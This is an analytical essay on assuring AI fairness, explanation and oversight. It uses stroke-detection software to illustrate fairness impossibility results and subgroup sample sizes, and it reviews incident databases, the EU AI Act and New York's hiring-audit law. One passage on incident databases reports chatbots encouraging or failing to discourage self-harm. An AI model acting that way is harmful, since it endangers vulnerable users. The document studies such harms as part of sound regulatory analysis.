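Certification marks are the easiest form of assurance for buyers to use, because a hospital manager with no time to read an assurance case can see at once whether a product carries a mark. But a general mark for the stroke software could not cover conditions in a particular hospital. Burr and Leslie suggest that certification could supply evidence for an assurance case, which seems better than using it to replace one. The value of a mark also depends on how thoroughly the certifier checks, as the Poly Implant Prothèse scandal showed.

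## Why wider properties are harder to assure than safety

The hospital in the fairness example decided to compare miss rates between groups. It could instead have compared false alarms, or how often a flag is right. Each comparison is a reasonable test of fairness, but software that passes one may be bound to fail another. A regulator setting a criterion for fairness would therefore have to decide which comparison matters most.

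### Measures of fairness that conflict

Suppose the maker of a cheaper stroke product tests it on 1,000 scans from younger patients and 1,000 from older patients, among whom strokes are twice as common. The product catches 80% of the strokes in each group, and half of its flags are right in each, so by these two measures it works equally well for both.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
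| Scans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scans that show a stroke | 100 | 200 |
| Strokes the product flags | 80 | 160 |
| False flags | 80 | 160 |
| Patients without a stroke | 900 | 800 |
| False alarm rate among them | 8.9% | 20% |

An older patient without a stroke is more than twice as likely to get a false flag as a younger one. If half the flags are right, the product produces one false flag for every correct one. It finds twice as many strokes among the older patients, so it also produces twice as many false flags there, and these are spread across fewer patients without strokes. The difference therefore doesn't come from a programming error.

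Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

False alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate (the share of patients who have the condition), and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right. The formula gives a false alarm rate of 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.8, or 8.9%, for the younger patients and 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, for the older ones. If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates have to differ.

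The maker could aim for a false alarm rate of 8.9% among older patients too, but then the share of strokes caught and the share of flags that are right could not both stay the same. If the product still caught 80% of older patients' strokes, about 69% of its flags for them would be right, and doctors would have good reason to take those flags more seriously than flags for younger patients. If only half the flags were right, as before, the product would miss 129 of the 200 strokes instead of 40.

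The dispute over the court software COMPAS had the same cause. In the data that ProPublica analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. The company preferred to measure whether a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups, and it roughly was. Chouldechova shows that when reoffending rates differ, meeting this measure makes some difference in error rates unavoidable, so ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates and the company's defence were both correct.

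Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for software that gives each person a risk score. They set three requirements. A score of 30% should mean a 30% risk in both groups, people who have the condition should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't have it. All three can hold only if the condition is equally common in both groups or the scores predict perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the same limit applies to retrained software or a panel of doctors.

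Engineers can reduce the conflict, though. If the product caught 95% of strokes and 90% of its flags were right, the false alarm rates would be 1.2% and 2.6%, a gap of about 1.5 percentage points instead of 11. The conflict also shrinks when base rates are close. With the original product and base rates of 10% and 11%, the false alarm rates would be 8.9% and 9.9%, which many people would accept as equal. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences between groups and found many models that were approximately fair by several conflicting measures. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), such research suggests that approximate fairness gets easier as models improve.

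*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that the conflict may disappear where people change their behaviour in response to a classifier, for instance by obeying a rule that it helps to enforce. This doesn't apply to stroke software, because patients can't choose whether to have a stroke.

A regulator could therefore set tolerances, but it would still have to choose which measure gets the tighter one, and that choice depends on what people do with the output. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) examines several hospital uses. It gives priority to avoiding missed cases in sepsis alerts, because each hour of delay can lead to deaths. When a system predicts death in intensive care, false alarms can also do serious harm, since they may prompt doctors to discuss ending treatment with a family too early. A false stroke flag mostly gets a healthy patient's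 scan read sooner, with some delay for others in the queue, so miss rates probably matter most there. In a court, a false alarm may deprive someone of their freedom. A single fairness criterion for all AI systems would therefore make little sense, but the same is true of a single safety test for both aircraft and infusion pumps.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair. Each criterion compares two groups by one measure, and if the groups' data differ at all, some measure outside the list will show a difference. For example, stroke-detection software could miss strokes equally often in men and women, but miss mainly small strokes in men and large ones in women. This is a very strict idea of fairness, however, and safety has a similar problem. No list of tests can prove that an oil platform has no undiscovered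 hazards, yet regulators accept safety cases. Matsui Smola and Smola also find that approximate fairness is achievable, but it reduces predictive power, and the reduction grows with the difference in base rates.

### Too few patients to compare

A regulator that settled on miss rates would still need enough patients to compare them. Suppose the software catches 90% of strokes in one group and 85% in the other. The standard formula for the number of stroke patients needed from each group is:

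n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10)]² / 0.05² ≈ 686

This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of scans show a stroke, the maker needs about 6,900 scans from each group. The hospital in the earlier example treats 100 minority stroke patients a year, so it would need almost seven years to collect enough cases. Detecting a gap half as large, between 90% and 87.5%, would require about 2,500 stroke patients from each group.

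People also belong to several groups at once. Two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations. If the smallest contains 1% of stroke patients, finding 686 patients in that group means testing about 68,600 stroke patients. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of how equally good clinical models can disagree about the same patients, had enough data for 75% of the groups it defined by a single trait, 31.3% of those defined by two traits, and none of those defined by three.

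An audit that finds no difference can thus mean very little. Roy and colleagues point out that the printed output looks the same whether there is no gap, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such groups as unresolved instead of fair. In its simulations, a planted gap showed up in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. For groups too small to test, the paper suggests examining how the system makes decisions, which features it uses and how people apply it. For a similar reason, aviation regulators rely on evidence about how companies develop software.

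A high overall score can hide poor results for a minority of patients. If software catches 96% of strokes and a fifth of stroke patients belong to a minority, it could catch as few as 80% of the strokes in that minority, because all the misses might be in that group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 of the studies reported both the number of patients in each sex, age or ethnic group and how well the product worked for each group. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Of the 117 studies of brain products, only 10 gave any results by group.

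Regulators' public documents also contain little evidence about fairness. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined public summaries for 691 devices and found no assessment of bias in 631 and no safety assessment results in 496. The missing information is therefore not limited to fairness, and the FDA may have seen tests that the summaries omit. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave patients' race or ethnicity. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product with results by age, sex or ethnicity. These gaps matter because *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of American research,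 found that several radiology systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups.

Privacy makes the evidence harder to collect. European data protection law treats ethnic origin as sensitive information, which organisations may use only under specific exceptions. Patients may decline to state their origin, or a clerk may guess it. With 30 combinations of traits, some groups in one hospital will contain only a few people, and a table of their results could reveal who had a stroke. A maker that holds no data on ethnicity protects patients' privacy better, but it can't check whether its software treats ethnic groups equally.

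### Explanation, autonomy and skill

Fairness has measures, though they are disputed. For explanation and human judgement, official tools often ask only whether an organisation has done something. *E-LENS*, the proposal for turning ethics assurance cases into questions for suppliers, criticises the EU expert group's checklist because it consists mostly of yes-or-no questions and offers no quantitative evaluation of explainability. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme and a European industry association, describes such concepts as nebulous and difficult to measure.

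Researchers could measure some of these wider properties with more effort. To test an explanation, they could show radiologists old scans, some wrongly flagged by the software, and see whether those who get the explanation reject more of the wrong flags. To test whether radiologists remain free to disagree, a hospital might count how often they override the software. But an override rate of 2% could mean that the software is excellent or that the radiologists have stopped checking it, so the hospital would also need to know how often they should have overridden it.

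Loss of skill is also measurable in principle. Researchers at four Polish centres reported in 2025 that doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall. To make the same comparison, a hospital would need its doctors' detection rate from before it bought the software, and few buyers think to measure it. Even with good data, a hospital would have no agreed standard for how much loss of skill is acceptable in exchange for better results while the software is working.

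### Harm that nobody reports

When an airliner crashes, there is rarely any doubt that something went wrong. International rules require an investigation that aims to prevent another accident, and flight recorders help investigators trace the cause. However, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) reports that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report, and that fear of blame discourages pilots from reporting smaller incidents.

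Unfairness often appears only in a comparison. A minority patient whose stroke the software missed can't tell whether it would have caught the same stroke in someone else. The doctor sees one missed stroke, which happens in every group. To detect the unfairness, someone has to collect hundreds of cases, record each patient's group and compare the rates of missed strokes. Some safety problems in medical software are just as hard to see, such as the network failure that would disable one patient in nine years at a single hospital. But even a perfect report of each individual case would not reveal this kind of unfairness unless someone compared the groups.

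*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that aviation's accident records inspired the AI Incident Database, which tries to do the same job for AI. The database relies mainly on news reports that volunteers submit. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters supplied more than 70% of its incidents. By 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents, and a similar monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 9,218.

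Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why AI incident databases miss slow and widespread harm. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If half the cases that reached each of these six steps passed it, only 1 in 64 would enter the database. A fatal driverless car crash passes all six steps easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) likewise warns that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

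The number of entries is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because some entries covered many cases, they estimated that the 12 represented 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. A rise in entries may also reflect more users or more press attention.

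Outsiders may learn little about the cause of even a well-known incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two accidents involving the same automated vehicle and similar harm, one in which the vehicle braked unexpectedly and one in which it misidentified a stop sign. Public incident databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, which may not be enough to tell such causes apart.

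Official reporting for medical devices has a different weakness. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI. The reports classify events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. Software that works worse for one ethnic group, or gets worse as the patients change, doesn't fit well under "malfunction", because it may be working exactly as its maker built it. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether a health professional had made them. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, possibly just because their makers reported more diligently.

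### Who could judge

A fairness test also needs a competent, independent person to check it. The British government has tried to encourage a market for this work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts that the market will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI, which would mean growth of about 30% a year.

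These figures are a poor guide to how many independent assessors are available. The department counts checks that developers and users carry out on their own systems as assurance. It says third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market and face numerous barriers. A large market could consist mostly of companies that advise their customers, with few willing to tell a customer that a product isn't good enough.

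Buyers also can't easily tell which assessors are competent. RAi UK reported in November 2025 that there was still no clear way to approve organisations that assess AI, and that audits were costly and needed expertise that smaller organisations often lack. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, partly addresses this by setting requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but a certificate for a company's management system does not show that a particular product is fair. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the British government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing, to build trust in AI and help the economy grow.

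A competent assessor still needs access to the system. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release, has strong technical staff and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A private firm checking stroke software for fairness is in a weaker position, since the maker can choose the assessor, decide which data to hand over and keep an unwelcome report to itself. Makers also choose and pay their notified bodies, but they can't sell the device without a certificate.

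### How much of the gap is age

Supporters of wider assurance can reply that safety once had the same problems. Its criteria also depend on value judgements, and some began as rough guesses, like aviation's target of one in a billion. Industries adopted safety cases partly because of accidents such as Piper Alpha and partly, as Porter and colleagues note, because their systems had grown more complex. On this view, fairness and the other wider properties are now where safety was decades ago.

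Lin and colleagues' figures give this some support. Only 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 had a reported assessment of demographic bias, compared with 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 onwards, the year the FDA recommended better monitoring of bias. Yet Walston and colleagues found no significant increase over time in published studies that give results by group. Makers may respond when a regulator asks for something, while time alone changes little, but the two reviews cover different documents, so comparing them can't settle this.

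The debate about fairness is about as old as the FAA's safety criteria for aircraft systems, and about 20 years older than offshore safety cases. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. In 1978 American agencies adopted a numerical threshold for hiring. They generally regarded a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold was as rough a convention as aviation's one in a billion, but employers and courts could apply it.

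The four-fifths rule doesn't transfer well to uses other than hiring. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend. The cheaper stroke product flags 16% of younger patients and 32% of older ones, so it would fail the rule badly. But flagging equal shares would mean missing strokes in older patients or raising needless alarms in younger ones. Regulators would have to set a suitable rule for each use, which is slow but possible.

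Wider harms can also become public disasters, though usually slowly. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Piper Alpha burned in a single night and a public inquiry followed at once, but the Dutch parents had to persuade officials, journalists and members of parliament that their separate cases formed a pattern.

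Time and money can reduce several of the obstacles. Hospitals can pool scans, and researchers are developing better ways to plan studies. For example, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* helps them estimate, before they collect data, how many patients a model needs for precise and fair predictions in important groups. The estimate depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Regulators can add a field for bias to their reporting forms, and professional bodies can train and examine assessors. Experiments can produce better measures of explanation and skill.

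Other obstacles will remain. As long as strokes are more common in one group and the software makes mistakes, the software will favour one group over the other by at least one measure of fairness. Some combinations of traits will stay too rare for statistical tests, even in data from a whole country. Studying how ten years of using the software affects radiologists takes ten years, and the hospital will probably have replaced the software several times by then.

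These obstacles limit what anyone can prove, but lawmakers can impose a duty without an exact threshold, as with ALARP. A regulator could choose a fairness measure and a tolerance for stroke software, require hospitals to pool their data and, for the smallest groups, accept evidence about how the software was developed. Some patients would still have grounds to call the result unfair by another measure, so the regulator would have to defend its choice as a judgement about which errors do the most harm.

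## Where the law already asks for more than safety

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has imposed a duty of this kind since May 2018. A hospital that runs every head scan through the stroke software processes health data on a large scale, so it must assess the risks to patients' rights before it starts. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the national data protection authority, which can forbid the processing. The law sets no numerical limit, and the authority normally sees only the cases that the hospital itself rates as high-risk.

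The law therefore already requires assurance of privacy, although trustworthiness assurance is commonly said to be "not mandated". That claim was more accurate for fairness, explanation and human oversight until the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act's duties on these properties do not apply yet, and lawmakers have already narrowed some of them.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

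A system can be high-risk under the Act for two reasons. The first is that its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and border control. The second is that it is a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside check before sale. Stroke software normally qualifies as a product. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, every AI device in class IIa or above counts as high-risk, which leaves out only the lowest class.

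Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements for the maker, which the Act calls the "provider":

- Article 9: identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Article 10: use data that represent the people on whom the system will be used, and look for bias that could harm them or lead to unlawful discrimination.
- Article 11: write technical documentation before sale.
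- Article 12: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13: give users clear instructions, including, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups.
- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it, and remain aware that they may come to rely on it too much.
- Article 15: achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

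The maker of the stroke software would have to look for the gap between its miss rates of 3% and 8%, try to reduce it, and probably tell hospitals about any gap that remained. This is more than American or European device law clearly requires. But none of the seven articles specifies how large a gap is too large, or whether miss rates are the right measure to compare.

Article 26 requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Article 27 also requires some organizations to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system,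 and how people can complain. They must also send the results to a supervisory authority, but don't have to wait for its approval.

Article 27 covers only systems that are high-risk because of their use, so a public hospital doesn't have to do this assessment for most AI devices. The stroke software might be an exception. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and software that sets the order in which a radiologist opens head scans could well count as one. If it doesn't, the hospital doesn't have to do the assessment, even though the software and its unequal miss rates would be the same either way.

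The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes it easier to collect evidence of bias. Makers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if other data is not enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Hospitals and makers of other AI systems now have similar permission, but for them the regulation "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

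The same regulation weakened a duty relevant to human judgement. Makers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

Set against the six parts of a mandated regime, the Act looks like this:

| Part | What the Act provides for wider properties | Main weakness |
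|---|---|---|
| Duty | Duties on makers and on organisations that use the system | Deferred until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Acceptance criterion | Remaining risk, including risk to rights, must be "judged to be acceptable" | No limits and no preferred measures |
| Argument | Technical documentation arranged by topic | No overall argument that the system is fair |
| Evidence | Data checks, tests against metrics set in advance, logs | The maker chooses the metrics |
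| Independent judge | A notified body for most AI medical devices | Usually nobody for hiring, credit or welfare systems |
| Follow-up in service | Monitoring, and reports of serious incidents | One incident seldom reveals unfairness |

The Act's rules on follow-up are broader than those for medical devices. A "serious incident" under the Act includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a maker that notices discrimination may have to report it even if nobody was injured.

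### Where the maker judges itself

Before selling software that ranks job applicants, a company checks its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration that it complies, and puts the CE mark on the product, with no outside examination required. The same procedure applies to nearly all uses in Annex III. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body, but a maker that fully applies harmonised standards can assess itself instead.

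A maker can also decide that its system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the list, because it poses no significant risk. The maker must document that decision and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see its reasoning. They can investigate systems already in use, order makers to correct or withdraw them, and fine a maker up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

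An independent assessor is therefore most common where the main danger is physical injury and rarest where it is unfairness. Even for products, the Act doesn't automatically require one. Under the 2026 regulation, a maker may continue to rely on harmonised standards, without a notified body, if the law for its product already allows this.

There is a practical case for self-assessment. Europe has few people who can competently test hiring software for bias, and a compulsory check by an incompetent assessor would add cost and false confidence. A maker that may be fined later also has some reason to assess its software properly. But most hospital software in England lacked the required safety cases when no outside body had to read them.

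### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology regulation at the University of Oxford, argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU confuses the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and in AI used by the public sector, they conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust, is overselling what the Act can achieve, and may leave people trusting systems more or less than those systems deserve.

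The maker of the stroke software might reasonably judge five late treatments a year acceptable, given how many patients get treatment sooner. A patient from the minority group could accept that calculation and still decline to rely on software that misses 8% of strokes in people like her. Her decision may also depend on whether the hospital has treated her family well and whether anyone would answer a complaint. The risk assessment leaves out these factors. It also leads to a certificate that is either granted or refused, although people usually trust things by degrees.

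Safety law also rests on a judgement about acceptable risk, but for British oil platforms the regulator can reject that judgement, and decades of court cases and guidance limit what an operator can call acceptable. Under the AI Act, the company that profits from a hiring system can itself judge that the remaining risk to applicants' rights is acceptable, and no comparable body of precedent limits its judgement. Laux and his colleagues wrote mainly about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The final text added Article 27, which makes some organisations consider the people affected but does not oblige them to ask those people what they would accept.

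### The new dates and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council postponed both, because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities and assessors that the Act needs. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
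|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where equivalent product law can replace some of the Act's requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to products such as medical devices, and equivalent rules for machinery are due |

Systems already on sale can remain exempt for longer. If a maker lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A stroke product that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay exempt for years. If retraining it to reduce the misses among minority patients counted as a significant change, all the duties would apply at once, so the maker might prefer to leave the software as it is.

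The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a maker that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to go out for public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management. The two bodies then adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by late 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave delayed standards as a reason for postponing the duties.

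Separate draft standards cover risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They could turn "appropriate" and "acceptable" into steps an assessor can check. They are less likely to set a maximum gap in miss rates between groups, because a standard has to suit hiring software as well as medical devices. ISO 14971 likewise lets the manufacturer set the limit on acceptable risk. A private committee would also have a weak mandate to decide how much inequality Europeans should tolerate.

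According to the European Commission, a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the maker lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council count safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such output. Makers therefore need evidence about something other than physical safety, but they don't need approval before release.

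### Products that face the Act only indirectly

Annex I of the AI Act sorts product laws into two groups. Products under Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly, alongside their own safety law. For products under Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly. The EU instead has to bring the Act's requirements into each sector's law, though in aviation, for example, it need only take them into account.

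Products fall under either section only on safety grounds. The 2026 regulation narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to a part that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software for convenience or user assistance normally falls outside the definition. If a lift's voice control recognises some accents poorly but this endangers nobody, the system is not high-risk and its maker has no duty under Article 10 to look for the bias.

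The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026, reasoning that the machinery law and the AI Act might overlap. Industrial AI received this exemption "following sustained pressure from Germany", according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the medical technology industry, which had also wanted an exemption.

The European Commission must now amend the machinery law by "adding health and safety requirements" for high-risk AI, according to the text reprinted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Those requirements must reflect the "relevant" parts of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and of its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

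Suppose a camera stops a factory machine whenever a worker's hand gets too close. If it recognises dark skin less reliably, workers with dark skin face a higher risk of injury, which a health and safety requirement can address. Suppose instead that it detects every hand but stops the machine needlessly when a worker wears loose religious clothing. Those workers are safe, but they produce less and may lose pay. Under the AI Act, the maker would have had to consider this as a risk to fundamental rights. It is much less clear that the machinery law will require the same.

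A lawyer who wanted to preserve the duty could point out that Articles 9 and 10 expressly mention fundamental rights and discrimination, and that the European Commission must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act and "take into account the objectives" of the Act, which include protecting fundamental rights. A machine maker's lawyer would reply that the Commission may add only health and safety requirements, and that the word "relevant" lets it leave out anything else. If the Commission added a rule against unequal pay caused by needless stops, the maker could ask a court to annul the rule for exceeding the power that Parliament and the member states had delegated.

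The second reading seems stronger for harms other than physical injury, because the references to objectives guide how the power is used without obviously extending it. Duties on bias will probably remain where bias affects safety. Privacy and equality law will still apply to the factory's owner, but the maker may no longer have to check for such harms before selling the machine.

The transfer also omits Article 26, so the new requirements need not include the duties on organisations that use high-risk AI. It omits Article 27 too, but this changes nothing for machinery, because that article covered machinery only if the system also had one of the uses in Annex III.

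### The dispute over medical devices

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would ease medical device law and change Annex I of the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the change would move devices from Section A to Section B, where the Act regulates AI less strictly. Device law would become the main framework for AI in medicine. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission would then update device law's requirements to take the AI Act into account, and could add detailed common specifications.

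The industry tried to get the same change sooner, through the negotiations that moved machinery. The European Parliament supported it, but the member states did not. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that the compromise of 7 May 2026 contained no exemption for devices. MedTech Europe immediately called the revision of device law "the critical vehicle" for reopening the question.

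MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues mainly against duplication. A company that makes software to find cancer in tissue samples already has to prove clinical validity, manage safety throughout the product's life and monitor the product after sale. The paper argues that a separate procedure for the AI in that software would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

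The argument is stronger on safety than on the wider properties. A fairness check may add little to patient safety but can still reveal that the software serves one group much worse than another. The complaint about a separate procedure is also overstated. The AI Act lets a maker include AI risks in its existing quality system, and a notified body can check both sets of requirements in one assessment. The extra documentation is still a burden, however, and assessors are scarce. The European Commission counted only 51 notified bodies for medical devices in December 2025, and a shortage had already caused delays.

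Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a brief by three academics, gives several reasons to keep devices in Section A. Device law deals mainly with safety and performance, and does not fully cover biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal results between groups of patients. It also focuses on manufacturers, whereas the AI Act places duties on hospitals too. Rules written later, through delegated acts and standards, have no guaranteed date or scope. The brief dates from March and addresses the earlier attempt, but its reasoning applies equally to the current one.

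The German Medical Association (2026) objected to the proposal's wording, which would require the European Commission only to take the AI Act's obligations "into account" when it writes rules for medical devices. The association believes this would permit weaker rules. It wants the text to name human oversight and hospitals' duties explicitly, and it wants the transfer to wait until the replacement rules take effect, to avoid a gap. Medical devices would have weaker guarantees than machinery, where the new requirements must at least reflect the relevant articles and have a deadline.

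On 15 July, six organisations called the proposed transfer an "unacceptable rollback" in a joint letter, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (BEUC, 2026). The signatories represented consumers, doctors, pharmacists, hospitals, digital rights groups and standards bodies, according to the European doctors' committee (CPME, 2026).

The European Parliament's public health committee approved the revision on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the European Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its warning suggests that the committee kept the transfer to Section B. Some TÜV-Verband members work as notified bodies and would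 earn money from more checks, though this doesn't make the warning wrong.

The vote did not change the law, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Until they do, medical devices remain in Section A, with duties that start in August 2028. The maker of the stroke software therefore can't be sure whether it will ever have to meet the Act's requirements on bias directly.

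### New York's audit law

New York City has a narrower fairness mandate, Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

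The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, and divides each rate by the highest one. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If White men have the highest rate, at 40%, and the software selects 20% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.5, far below the American four-fifths threshold. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can comply by publishing the 0.5 and then use the software. A rejected applicant might win a discrimination case under other laws, but she would have to bring it herself.

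*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, measured how many employers complied. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The others did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software. Others could decide that a manager's judgement counted for more than the software's score, which would put them outside the law's scope. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring its duty, and Wright and colleagues named their paper after this problem. An employer with bad results also has a reason to choose the interpretation under which it need not publish them.

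The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

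Complaints were a poor basis for enforcing this law, because rejected applicants can't compare their treatment with other applicants' and may not know that the employer used software. New York established a duty concerning fairness, a standard form of evidence and a role for an independent auditor, but it set no acceptance criterion, and the auditor can't stop an employer from using a biased product.

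### American rules for clinical software

The US Department of Health and Human Services issued two rules in 2024 on bias in clinical software, one for organisations that use it and one for companies that sell electronic health records.

Under the first, hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money must not discriminate through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. What counts as reasonable depends partly on a hospital's size and resources, and on what the tool's maker has told it. A hospital doesn't have to submit its evidence to anybody before it starts using a tool.

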